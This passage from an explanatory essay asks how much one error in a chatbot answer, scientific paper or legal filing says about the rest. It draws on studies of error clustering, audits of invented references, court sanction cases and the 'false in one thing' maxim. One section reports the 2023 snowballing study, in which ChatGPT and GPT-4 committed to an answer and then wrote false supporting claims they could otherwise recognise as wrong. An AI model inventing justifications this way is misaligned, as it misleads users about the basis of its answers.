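The 57% and 19% were chosen to fit the data, and the calculation ignores the decline from the first fact to the fifth. Still, it shows that streaks alone are not evidence that one error causes another. Some of the clustering also comes from combining 16 models, because a run of correct facts is more likely to come from a stronger model. This effect is probably small. If the models' accuracies were spread evenly between 30% and 50%, where most of them fell, the differences between models would supply about a tenth of the variation needed to produce the table. A reader who always uses the same chatbot learns nothing from this part of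 the clustering.

The same study offers a better way to separate the two explanations, because the researchers also asked every question alone. If earlier mistakes caused most of the later ones, the models would often have answered the later questions correctly when asked them separately. But a fact was right in both formats or wrong in both 73% to 78% of the time. If a model gets 45% of facts right when asked alone and 40% in the long reply, with 75% agreement between the two, then three quarters of its errors in the long reply are on facts it also gets wrong when asked alone. Earlier errors can have caused at most part of the remaining quarter.

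Clustering helps a spot-checker under either explanation. If one error causes others, the reader should distrust whatever follows from it, and a new chat may get those parts right. If the topic is the cause, any error in the reply is evidence against all the other facts on that topic, and asking again probably won't help. Someone who asks about a little-known river should expect errors before checking anything, so finding one should lower their trust in the rest of the answer less than it would on a well-known topic.

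The study covers only small models answering from memory, and every question had one short, definite answer taken from a Wikipedia page. It therefore shows that the accuracy of one fact a reader could look up predicts the accuracy of another. It did not test whether it also predicts the accuracy of a judgement, such as whether the radiators are large enough.

### When an error does cause others

Experiments on an older generation of chatbots found that some errors caused others. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that usually take several steps to answer. The sets covered whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a traveller could get from one city to another, given a list of twelve flights.

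ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote "yes" or "no" as the first word more than 95% of the time, before working anything out, and then wrote an explanation to match. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is 9685). When the researchers asked in a separate session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims in this way, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models evidently had the information to avoid many of these errors but made them because they had already given a wrong answer, which the researchers call snowballing.

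The rejection rates may be somewhat too high. In the paper's examples, the correct reply to the follow-up question is always "no", so a model inclined to say "no" would seem to recognise its mistakes.

The design also connects the two errors more closely than usual. Every number in the first set was prime, so a model that called one composite could support that answer only with false factors. The reader can test the reason for the central claim in a minute by multiplying 13 by 745. A correct product would have proved that the number isn't prime, but the number could still be composite if the product is wrong, since a model can reach a correct conclusion by bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen, but a set that contains only primes can't show how often, so it gives no likelihood ratio for a failed check.

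Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the errors. They made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates were at most 10% on the primes and 30% on the flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, because a mistake in an early step led to others. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so readers probably see the simplest version of this problem less often than they did in 2023.

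### Longer answers use up what the model knows

In ordinary descriptive prose, one error seems to have little effect on the chance of another. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested biographies of 183 people that GPT-4o wrote at lengths from 100 to 500 words. Software split each biography into single statements and checked them against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia didn't support them. The software agreed with human judges 89% of the time. Accuracy was 94.5% at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. If the longer versions kept the facts in the shorter ones, the additional 400 words were about 89.5% accurate.

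To find out why, the researchers altered a fact in the opening sentence, for example moving Harrison Ford's birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and let GPT-4o continue from the false version. The accuracy of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the accuracy of everything after the first sentence was 91.2%, slightly higher than the 90.8% with the true version. A wrong birthday is a mild test, though, because little else in a biography follows from it. If GPT-4o had confused Ford with another actor of the same name, the accuracy of the later sentences would probably have fallen much more.

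They also measured whether wrong statements came in runs. The correlation between errors in neighbouring statements was about 0.1, and it was close to zero for statements further apart. In a biography with 9.5% of its statements wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means a wrong statement is followed by another wrong one 19% of the time, compared with 9% after a correct statement. Neighbouring statements often come from the same sentence, so some of these pairs may be one mistake counted twice.

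This result doesn't contradict the streaks in the five-question test, because Zhao and colleagues compared each statement with the average of its own biography. Suppose that 30% of the statements in an obscure actor's biography are wrong and 2% of those in a film star's, with the errors scattered at random in both. Neither biography would show a correlation between neighbouring statements, but a reader who found an error in a biography would have good reason to think it was more like the obscure actor's than the film star's. The test shows that errors in these biographies rarely cause others, but it can't show whether some biographies are much worse than others.

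The researchers' best explanation for the lower accuracy of longer answers is that a model uses its more reliable facts first and has to add less reliable ones when asked for more text. They tested this by requesting either 400 words about one part of a person's life or 200 words about each of two parts. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher with two parts (for example, 85.4% against 82.5% for early life and personal life). In one case, GPT-4o's 100-word biography of an Indian judge gave February 2010 as the start of his time as chief justice of a state's high court. The 200-word version wrongly gave 2009.

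An answer can therefore start with correct facts and become less reliable as it goes on, even when no error causes another. This is another reason to check an incidental detail from a long passage instead of the person's birth date. These experiments used one 2024 model without web search, whereas a system that searches can look for more facts when it runs out.

### Applying the measured clustering to better systems

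The average accuracy of the models in these studies ranged from under 20% to over 90%, so a common measure of clustering helps to compare them. Let ρ be the correlation between the correctness of two claims in the same answer. It equals V ÷ (m × (1 − m)), where m is the average accuracy and V is the variance between answers, as before. The formulas for an unchecked claim's expected accuracy then become

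> after a pass: m + ρ × (1 − m)
>
> after a failure: m − ρ × m

The gap between the two results equals ρ. In the five-question test, the results were 45% and 30%, so ρ was about 0.15. The invented example of careful and careless answers had a ρ of 0.10, which looks reasonable by comparison. For larger models with web search, the differences in accuracy between well-known, little-cited and recent papers in Rao and Callison-Burch's test give a rough ρ of 0.08, assuming each type makes up a third of requests.

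| Clustering (ρ) | Expected accuracy after one pass | Expected accuracy after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| 0.05 | 93.0% | 88.0% |
| 0.10 | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| 0.15 | 93.7% | 78.7% |

The table applies these values to a chatbot whose claims are right 92.6% of the time, the starting point used earlier. Nobody has shown that the correlation stays the same as models improve, so the last row is a guess. Even in that row, one passed check raises the expected accuracy of the remaining claims by only about a point, while one failed check lowers it by 14. A confirmed error is therefore a reason to check more claims on the same topic.

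### Links to the wrong paper

Citation errors may follow a different pattern from factual errors, because a model can get the information right and attach the wrong source to it. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested this with biomedical research questions that scientists have not settled. Three models with search tools, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, produced 4,863 citations, each with an identifier from a database of papers or clinical trials. More than 99% of the identifiers led to a real record. According to the main AI judge, 15.9% of these records did not support the claim they were attached to, and a second AI judge put the figure at 10.6%.

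In one case, a model wrote that an mRNA vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 remained at about 91%. The figure was roughly right, and the text named the right trial, but the identifier in the citation led to an ophthalmology study with no mention of a vaccine. A reader who followed the link might well have concluded that the model had invented the figure.

To see whether citing the wrong paper goes with weaker answers in general, Jeong checked whether each of 879 answers made this mistake and whether it met a requirement to back a specified claim with real evidence. The risk ratio was 1.07 (95% interval 0.88 to 1.31), where 1 means no association. A stricter version of the requirement, which called for a citation that supported its claim, gave a risk ratio of 1.06 and an odds ratio of 1.33. Together these ratios imply rates of roughly 82% and 77% in the two groups.

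The interval around that odds ratio runs from 0.93 to 1.89. In the five-question test, the odds ratio for neighbouring facts, 45% against 30%, is 1.91, so Jeong's test could have missed a link nearly as strong as the one between two facts on the same topic. Jeong acknowledges that the result fails to refute independence but does not establish it. If 1.33 were the true value, and finding a wrong-paper citation were as informative as not finding one, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.87 for an answer with such a citation and 1.15 for an answer without one. Either would barely change a reader's estimate.

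The test may also understate the connection. The judges read only titles and abstracts, and they sometimes disagreed with each other. People without medical training flagged fewer citations than the AI judges and agreed with them only moderately. Judging errors usually make a real connection look weaker. Every answer also cited at least two sources, and one good source could be enough to meet the requirement. Of the answers that met it despite a wrong-paper citation, 73% also had a citation that supported its claim.

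A more serious limit is that the test could not measure whether an answer was true, because the questions have no agreed answers. It measured whether an answer backed a claim with evidence. Wrong-paper citations might be associated with false claims even if they are not associated with unsupported ones.

Citation errors and content errors could plausibly be separate, because a model may write most of the content from memory and add identifiers from its searches. A reader could then infer little about the content from an error in the identifiers. Such a citation would be unfaithful in the sense described earlier, and its source would also fail to support the claim. This explanation is plausible because search tools made little difference in two tests. On 423 of the hardest questions, GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 59.6% with its search tools and 55.6% without them, a difference that could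 be due to chance. GLM-5.1 did no better with tools than without on a larger set of hard questions.

### Right answers with the wrong passage

Researchers can measure this more cleanly when the questions do have answers. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,897 questions about PDF documents averaging 41 pages. Each model had to answer and mark the part of the page that contained its evidence. A response counted as fully correct only if both the answer and the marked evidence were acceptable.

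| Model | Average answer score, out of 100 | Responses with a right answer and right evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

The first column averages partial marks, so subtracting the second column from it doesn't give the exact share of right answers with wrong evidence. Still, the four models have almost the same answer scores but differ enormously in their ability to point to the evidence. A reader who judged Qwen3.6-Plus by the passages it marked would have rejected many correct answers.

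Those answers probably came from the documents, because the researchers had discarded every question that one large model could answer without seeing any document. The models seem to have read the right passage and then reported the wrong place. Part of the problem may be that they had to report positions on a page, which an ordinary chatbot that links to a web page doesn't have to do. In one example, a model answered correctly but some of the areas it marked were blank. However, slightly misplaced boundaries accounted for only 1% to 5% of the failures, while marking the wrong page or the wrong part of a page accounted for 35% to 52%.

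Within each model, the ability to answer correctly is partly linked to the ability to find good evidence. Answers tended to improve as the evidence did, with some fluctuation, though there was no clear pattern among responses with very poor evidence. Finding the right text also helps a model to answer. When Ma and colleagues gave four smaller models only the relevant document instead of several, the models' answer scores rose by 5 to 13 points. The published trend doesn't include the counts needed to calculate a likelihood ratio, but it suggests that a correct passage is mild evidence that the answer is right, and that a wrong passage from a model with poor citation skills is hardly evidence that the answer is wrong.

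### Which claims in an answer are linked

In the heat pump reply, the year the grant scheme opened and the size of the grant are the pair of claims most like the pairs in the five-question test. Both are simple facts about one subject, taken from the same page. If the year is wrong, the owner should also look up the 5,000 figure, whether the model misread the page or never opened it.

The model calculated the 4,000 kilowatt-hours from an efficiency of three units of heat per unit of electricity. If the trial reported 2.5, the house would need 4,800, even if the model divided correctly. Snowballing involves claims like these, where one depends on another. An owner who finds an error should therefore identify the statements that depend on it and recalculate those before checking the rest.

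A wrong link, by contrast, is a reason to test the reply's other links, but it is weak evidence about whether a heat pump will save money. If the link for the field trial opens a paper about insulation, the evidence from Jeong and Ma and colleagues suggests that the figure of three may still be right, so the owner should search for the trial by name.

None of these studies compares a fact a reader can look up with an expert judgement like the one about the radiators. The five-question test compared facts with other facts, and the citation studies compared sources with answers. A link might exist, because a system that found good information about the house type might get both the efficiency and the radiators right. But the reply gives no source for the radiator claim, and the owner never described the radiators. A model with no information about them would have to guess, even if it copied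 the grant accurately.

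## What a fake reference in a paper or court filing says about the rest

A fabricated reference in a chatbot's answer is evidence about the chatbot's reliability. In a published paper or court filing, it also shows that somebody signed the document without opening one of its sources, and that person may have left other parts unchecked too. Thousands of papers and court filings now contain such references, and in some cases researchers, opponents or judges have then examined the rest of the document.

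### Counting invented references in science

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which post manuscripts before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The researchers searched for each title in two large indexes and found 95.1% of them. They then removed entries that weren't academic references, repaired badly extracted titles and looked up the remainder in Google Scholar.

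Some real references still matched nothing, so the researchers used the unmatched share from before chatbots were common as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. The unmatched share stayed fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The researchers think the true number is higher, because they accepted any reference whose title roughly matched a real one.

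This method estimates a total, but it can't show whether a particular unmatched reference is invented. Three other audits looked at individual references. Badalova and Mayr (*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, 2026) summarise the one that Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2026. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (*HalluCitation Matters*, 2026) used software to flag unmatched titles in papers from three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP), then checked the flagged papers by hand. Ansari (*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated references that GPTZero, an AI detection company, had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

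| Audit | Papers searched | Papers with an invented reference | Most recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million, biomedical | 2,810 | 1 in 277 (early 2026) |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842, language technology | 295 | 1 in 27 (EMNLP 2025) |
| Ansari | 4,841, NeurIPS 2025 | 53 | 1 in 91 |

Every rate that anyone has tracked over time is rising. Topaz and colleagues found that one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, and Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

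The totals are much harder to reconcile. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in more than three years of papers, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, and an invented reference may well have neither. The larger estimate could also include some real works that the indexes didn't cover, if authors have cited more such works since 2022.

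### One fake reference and the others in the list

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Of the 53 NeurIPS papers, about 49 had one or two invented references and the other four had 4 to 13.

Invented references nevertheless cluster strongly. The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 in 2.5 million papers. If they had been scattered at random, hardly any paper would have contained two, but the affected papers contained 1.44 on average. Finding one therefore raises the expected number of others in the same paper from about 0.0016 to at least 0.44. Even so, the average paper had about 50 references, so roughly 99% of the other references in an affected paper probably exist.

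When software used by Sakai and colleagues could not match one cited title in a paper, a check by hand confirmed an invented reference in only 5% of cases. The share was 14% with two unmatched titles, 41% with three and 61% with four. If each unmatched title had an independent 5% chance of being invented, the share with three would be about 14%. The researchers explain that text-extraction errors seldom affect several references in the same paper, so several failures together point to a common cause. A reader who can't find one reference should try a few more before drawing any conclusion about the paper.

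### What else differs about the affected papers

arXiv's moderators, with help from automated screening, turn away submissions that fall short of its standards. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts.

This means that if a reader picks one reference at random from a submission and it is invented, the odds that the moderators rejected the submission rise by a factor of 4.5. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of invented references were in manuscripts that passed moderation. If the two figures describe the same period, rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references, and finding an invented one raises the probability of rejection from 6% to 21%. Finding a genuine one lowers it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

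The moderators don't check reference lists systematically, but they may have noticed some of the fakes, so their judgement isn't entirely independent. They also judge whether a submission is acceptable scholarly work, not whether its results are right.

Among papers good enough to publish, a fake reference seems to be a much weaker sign of poor quality. The highest-impact journals had the fewest invented references and the lowest-impact journals had the most, but across the broad middle range the rate varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no clear trend. At ICLR, another AI conference, reviewers gave some submissions with invented references 8 out of 10. Reviewers apparently don't look up references very often, since 85.3% of the invented ones in a set of bioRxiv preprints were still there when journals published the papers.

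In arXiv, last authors on papers with fake references had also published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, and in PubMed Central 27% fewer. The output of those with fake references then grew about twice as fast as that of comparable authors in arXiv, and three times as fast in SSRN. A fake reference is therefore partly a sign of inexperience or fast writing, so finding one should change a reader's estimate of the rest of the paper less if they already know the author is inexperienced or writes quickly.

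Affected papers also cite more productive and more frequently cited authors in their real references. The researchers found this by removing the invented references and comparing the rest with those in papers from the same month and subfield that had equally long reference lists. The difference is probably because a model suggested many of the real references too, since models recall famous work best. However, the researchers did not match the papers on the authors' experience, and newcomers may cite famous people with or without a chatbot. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. If this explanation is right, a fake reference is a reason to suspect that the paper has overlooked relevant work by less famous authors, even if every other reference is genuine.

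### One case in fifty-eight

These audits could test whether the other references exist, but not whether they support the text. In court, the opposing side has a strong incentive to check that support.

In January 2025 a Chicago jury found that lead paint in a Chicago Housing Authority apartment had caused brain damage in two children, and returned a $24 million verdict against the authority. The authority's lawyers asked the judge to overturn it. Their motion cited *Mack v. Anderson*, a decision that supposedly allowed evidence about other sources of contamination, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025). The families' lawyers couldn't find the decision. The authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, conceded that one of its lawyers had used AI and not verified the result.

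At a hearing in July, lead counsel said nobody had expected him to check over 58 cases, and he told the judge three times that the problem concerned only one. By then the admitted fake had made the opponents suspicious, and according to Above the Law (2025), a legal news site, they went back through the firm's other filings as well. They found fourteen places in the original motion that cited cases for things the courts had not decided. In one, the motion said the Illinois Supreme Court had approved a reduction in damages, when that court had refused to reduce a $12 million award. In another, it said the jury had awarded too much, when the court had ordered a new trial because the jury had awarded too little. Two earlier filings contained about a dozen more errors, including a second invented case.

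Checking only that the other 57 cases existed would apparently have revealed nothing wrong with the motion. But if the fourteen errors concerned fourteen different cases, someone who read three of the 57 at random would have had a 58% chance of finding at least one. About a quarter of the real citations had errors, compared with 14.5% for medical authors. The judge wrote that the errors were "not nuanced differences in interpretation".

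The firm blamed AI only for the two invented cases, not for the other errors. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT worked on all three filings, so ChatGPT may have produced the false holdings too. Either way, anyone who had read the cited cases would have noticed the errors, and the invented cases were good evidence that nobody had.

The judge imposed penalties of $59,500. He struck the section that relied on *Mack* and the section on damages, where the false holdings were concentrated, but refused to strike the whole motion.

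The families' lawyers made the same mistake on a smaller scale. According to *Fake Law, Real Trouble*, an article by the Illinois law firm HeplerBroom, their motion for sanctions contained a quotation about candour that they had found by asking ChatGPT, and the quotation doesn't appear in the decision they cited. The motion's main claim was still correct. The judge confirmed that the other side's errors went far beyond one case, and granted the motion in part.

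### Fourteen cases in sixty

The filing in the earlier sampling example, with 14 invented references among 60, comes from a New York trademark dispute, *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*. In February 2026, federal judge Katherine Polk Failla found that one defendant's lawyer had misused AI in three filings. His first brief contained the 14 invented cases. Another defendant's lawyer had also reported that eight of the 46 real cases, about one in six, didn't contain the quotations attributed to them, so here too the invented cases came with misquoted real ones.

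The lawyer said he had found cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but admitted he hadn't fully checked the citations himself. When the judge ordered him to explain, his response attributed a quote to a well-known decision about fake citations. The words came from an article on the risks of ChatGPT on the website of Goldberg Segalla, the firm in the Illinois case. His next brief cited another case that doesn't exist. A real case with a similar name dealt with the law in question, and the opposing side had cited it correctly.

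The client lost because the judge entered a default judgment. She did so because the lawyer repeatedly failed to verify his filings and refused to admit it, not because she found the client's legal arguments wrong. The loss therefore doesn't count as a case where fake references predicted a bad argument.

### Lawyers who still win

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal technology company. Charlotin records invented and misrepresented cited cases separately. For example, the entry for one British immigration case has one invented decision and four misrepresented ones.

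He told the news agency AFP that a lawyer caught this way loses all credibility, but that some still win because "they were right on the merits". The AFP report in The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), describes a Louisiana lawyer whose motion contained seven invented or misrepresented quotations. The judge fined him $1,000 but still granted part of the motion.

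Charlotin doesn't say how often this happens, and the database would be a poor guide to the rate because it lists only filings that a judge noticed and wrote about. Judges probably write more about a filing full of errors than about one with a single bad citation, so the Illinois pattern may be more common in the database than among all filings with a fake reference. A win also doesn't show that the rest of a filing was sound, since judges research the law themselves and a party can be right for reasons its lawyer never gave.

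A fake reference sometimes accompanies a bad case. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, a New York appeal in which the court fined a lawyer $5,000 for invented citations and fined both lawyer and client $2,500 for bringing a frivolous appeal.

### Diligence, AI use and the argument

An invented reference is close to proof that the author didn't read that source. How much doubt it casts on the rest depends on who wrote what. In the Illinois case, the lawyer who supplied *Mack* had worked on the two other filings with errors. In a paper with ten authors, one person may have assembled the background section while others ran the experiment. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are much less common in papers by larger teams, perhaps because somebody is more likely to notice. A reader who finds one should next read other sources cited in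 the same section, not just confirm that they exist.

An invented reference is weaker evidence that AI wrote the document. Authors can copy a false reference from Google Scholar, reference software or somebody else's paper, and Sakai and colleagues advise against penalising authors on this evidence alone. Topaz and colleagues list deliberate fraud as another possible cause. Ansari traced one invented NeurIPS reference to an earlier manuscript that contained the same fake. He suspects that a model had learned it from there, but the author could have copied it. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate of invented references rises with the estimated use of AI in writing (a correlation of 0.44). But using AI to format a bibliography puts the results at much less risk than using it to write the analysis.

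The hardest thing to infer from a fake reference is whether the main argument is true, and the answer differs between law and science. A legal argument rests largely on earlier decisions, so it loses part of its support when one of them does not exist. An experimental paper depends mainly on its own data, which can be sound even if the introduction cites a paper that does not exist. A review article is more like a legal brief, because its conclusions come from the works it cites. None of these audits tested whether papers with fake references had wrong results more often than other papers.

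Where the fake appears also matters. The authority's lawyers cited *Mack* on the question that lead counsel admitted he "kept losing", where a real favourable decision would have helped most. A model asked for such a decision can produce one even if none exists, so an invented case there suggests that the lawyers had no real one to cite. An invented reference barely weakens the argument if it supports an uncontroversial background statement alongside three genuine references.

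## The courtroom rule "false in one thing, false in everything"

The judge in the Chicago lead paint case struck two sections of the motion and let the rest stand. Courts have often been harsher on witnesses. Under the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, which Crichton applied to newspapers, a court can reject all of a witness's testimony if the witness lied about one matter. Judges have long disagreed about how far the rule should go, and some of their reasons for limiting it also apply to chatbots.

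### From a duty to a permission

The maxim appears repeatedly in the English treason trials of the late seventeenth century, and Fisher (1997), in *The Jury's Rise as Lie Detector*, suspects that it is older. He describes the original rule as mandatory: jurors who caught a witness lying under oath had to presume the witness unreliable. By the early nineteenth century, English judges were telling juries that they could presume this but did not have to. In 1809, Lord Ellenborough reasoned that somebody who has sworn falsely about one fact may still feel bound by an oath later.

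American judges used the maxim too. In *The Betsy* (1815), heard in the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Massachusetts, a merchant firm had used a false invoice and affidavit to claim more of a ship's cargo than it owned. The firm later produced proof of its real share. The court said this proof would ordinarily have been entirely satisfactory, and its only difficulty was the earlier fraud. It called the maxim one of "sound morals".

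Justice Joseph Story gave the classic American statement of the rule in the Supreme Court case *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822). The *Independencia*, a warship of Buenos Ayres, had captured Spanish property after a stay in Baltimore. The Spanish owners wanted it back, arguing that the ship's captain had illegally armed and manned the ship in a neutral country. Their witnesses agreed on this, but contradicted one another on other points and swore to facts they must have known were false.

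Story wrote that if witnesses differ over an immaterial detail that people easily get wrong, the likely cause is the weakness of the human mind. But he thought a witness can hardly be mistaken about the country of his birth, or about whether he sailed on a particular voyage. If he gets such a fact wrong, courts are "bound upon principles of law and morality and justice" to apply the maxim.

Many American courts now treat the rule as an inference jurors may draw, though some still apply it more strictly. At the O.J. Simpson murder trial in 1995, Judge Lance Ito told the jury to distrust a witness who had been "willfully false in one material part" of their testimony.

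### Why the lie must be wilful and material

An honest mistake is not evidence that a witness is dishonest. Suppose 70% of witnesses are honest, every witness misremembers a certain detail 10% of the time, and dishonest witnesses lie about it another 20% of the time. If a witness gets the detail wrong and nobody knows why, the probability that the witness is honest falls from 70% to 44%. It drops to zero if the witness clearly lied, but stays at 70% if the cause was clearly a lapse of memory, because honest and dishonest witnesses have such lapses equally often.

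Judges therefore try to rule out mistake before applying the maxim. In *The Helen W. Martin* (1910), sailors gave opposite accounts of whether a piece of a ship's gear had broken. The court found the conflict "unexplainable on the theory of mistake" and then applied the maxim to one man, whom two disinterested officers of another ship had contradicted on important points.

A falsehood is material if it matters to the case. People remember trivial details badly, so their errors about them are usually innocent, but a lie on an important point shows what a witness will do when something is at stake. The test may be whether the witness thought the point was important. In *Ani v. Bondi* (2025), Judge Daniel Bress describes an asylum seeker who lied about whether she was living with her husband because she thought the fact was crucial. It turned out to be irrelevant, but the court still held the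 lie against her.

### What independent evidence can rescue

Jurors may still believe a liar's testimony if other evidence supports it, because that evidence doesn't depend on the liar's honesty. Story relied on such evidence in his case. The captain admitted enlisting men in Baltimore, and his own witnesses put the number at about thirty. The Court concluded that he had illegally enlarged his crew, so the witnesses it had refused to trust were right on that point.

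Appeal courts still send cases back when a judge extends disbelief to too much of the evidence. In *Kalulu v. Garland* (2024), Judge Lawrence VanDyke accepted the finding that an asylum seeker was not credible, but returned her case because the immigration authorities hadn't properly evaluated her supporting evidence. The National Immigrant Justice Center, a legal aid organisation, summarises two 2006 cases in which an appeal court rejected similar reasoning. In *Hanaj v. Gonzales*, an immigration judge had discounted the whole claim, including evidence of torture, because a laboratory thought one birth certificate was forged. In *Ayi v. Gonzales*, the judge had excluded medical evidence of torture and then found the applicant not credible.

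When outside evidence confirms some details of a story, the details that nobody can confirm also become more believable, because someone inventing the story would probably have got the confirmed ones wrong. This kind of corroboration is the closest thing in law to passing a spot check. How much it helps depends on who could have known the confirmed details.

American courts judge an anonymous tip partly by whether the details police confirm are ones an outsider could have known. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), a caller told police that a woman would leave a certain apartment, drive a particular car to a named motel and have cocaine with her. Officers watched her set off as described and stopped her. The Supreme Court called it a close case but upheld the stop, largely because outsiders can't ordinarily predict such movements. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a caller said that a young man in a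 plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found him there, searched him and found a gun. The Court held the search unlawful because anyone walking past could have described his shirt, so confirming that detail didn't show that the caller knew about a hidden weapon. The year a grant scheme opened is a similar detail, since anyone can look it up.

### Posner's objection and the reply

The best-known modern criticism of the maxim is in *Kadia v. Gonzales* (2007), where Judge Richard Posner wrote for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago. Henry Kadia said authorities in Cameroon had repeatedly arrested and tortured him for his politics. An immigration judge disbelieved him because his testimony didn't match his written statement and his documents looked odd.

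Posner wrote that the judge had failed to separate material lies from innocent mistakes, trivial inconsistencies and harmless exaggerations. In effect, the judge had applied a discredited doctrine that John Henry Wigmore, the leading American scholar of evidence, had called "primitive psychology". Posner observed that witnesses are prone "to fudge, to fumble, to misspeak, to misstate, to exaggerate", and that few trials would reach a judgment if every slip discredited a witness entirely. Wigmore also thought the maxim unnecessary, since it only tells jurors what they may do anyway.

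Several of the supposed falsehoods in *Kadia* were the judge's mistakes. Kadia had testified that before his release he signed a promise not to demonstrate, while his statement said he was released "on condition". The judge saw a contradiction, but the promise was the condition of his release. The judge also suspected that Kadia had forged a supporting affidavit, because "diehard" was written as "die heart" in both the affidavit and Kadia's statement. Posner found that this is a common variant in Cameroon.

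One discrepancy was real but minor. Kadia gave 8 January as the date of one arrest in his testimony and 28 January in his statement, more than four years after the event. Posner didn't conclude that Kadia was truthful, and said that other anomalies might have justified disbelief. He also accepted that some slips, even on side issues, show that a witness is "a liar or his memory completely unreliable".

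The reply to Posner is that a known lie is evidence of willingness to lie. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, relied on this reasoning in *Li v. Holder* (2013), written by Judge Carlos Bea. Enying Li, who was from China, sought asylum because of her religion and because officials had forced her to have an abortion. The immigration judge found material inconsistencies in the religious claim and rejected both claims. The appeals court upheld the decision, with Judge Morgan Christen dissenting. The majority reasoned that someone who lies wilfully about one important matter deserves little trust on another, and that the same person had testified to both claims.

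Posner and the Ninth Circuit disagree less than they seem to, since his examples are mostly innocent errors and the court's rule requires a conscious falsehood. How much a deliberate lie about one subject reveals about another depends on whether truthful people tell the same lie. People who genuinely fear persecution have a strong motive to deceive officials who might send them home. If genuine refugees were half as likely as other applicants to have committed a given fraud, discovering it would lower a 50% chance that an applicant was genuine to 33%, but if they were equally likely, the chance would stay at 50%. The Ninth Circuit has recognised something like this in an exception for people who lie to get into the United States and escape persecution.

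### The dispute in asylum law

Asylum cases are a hard test of the maxim because the applicant is often the only witness. Before 2005, the Ninth Circuit ignored minor discrepancies that didn't go "to the heart of the claim". But if an immigration judge identified even one valid discrepancy that did, the court had to uphold the judge's decision not to believe the applicant.

The REAL ID Act of 2005 changed the first half of this. It requires judges to consider "the totality of the circumstances", including demeanour, plausibility and consistency. Judges may also weigh any inaccuracy or falsehood, even if it doesn't go to the heart of the claim. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated this as a revival of the maxim. Posner doubted that. He read the Act as letting a judge count a peripheral error only as one circumstance among many, so a judge couldn't reject otherwise persuasive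 testimony over a misspelling. His remarks weren't binding, because Kadia had applied before the Act took effect.

The Ninth Circuit kept the second half of its old rule for another sixteen years, so one valid reason, now of any kind, was still enough to uphold a finding of disbelief. In *Alam v. Garland*, an immigration judge gave seven reasons for disbelieving a Bangladeshi applicant who would otherwise have received asylum. The government defended only two of them, and a three-judge panel upheld the result on one. In 2021 a larger group of the court's judges reheard the case *en banc*, and Chief Judge Sidney Thomas's opinion overruled the single-factor rule. No fixed number of inconsistencies now requires a court to accept or reject a finding of disbelief. Soon afterwards, in *Kumar v. Garland*, the Ninth Circuit found most of an immigration judge's reasons unsound and sent the case back.

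The court had also made the opposite error by requiring its judges to treat an applicant's testimony as true unless the immigration authorities had expressly disbelieved it. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Garland v. Ming Dai* (2021). A reader who treats every claim not yet shown to be false as confirmed makes much the same assumption.

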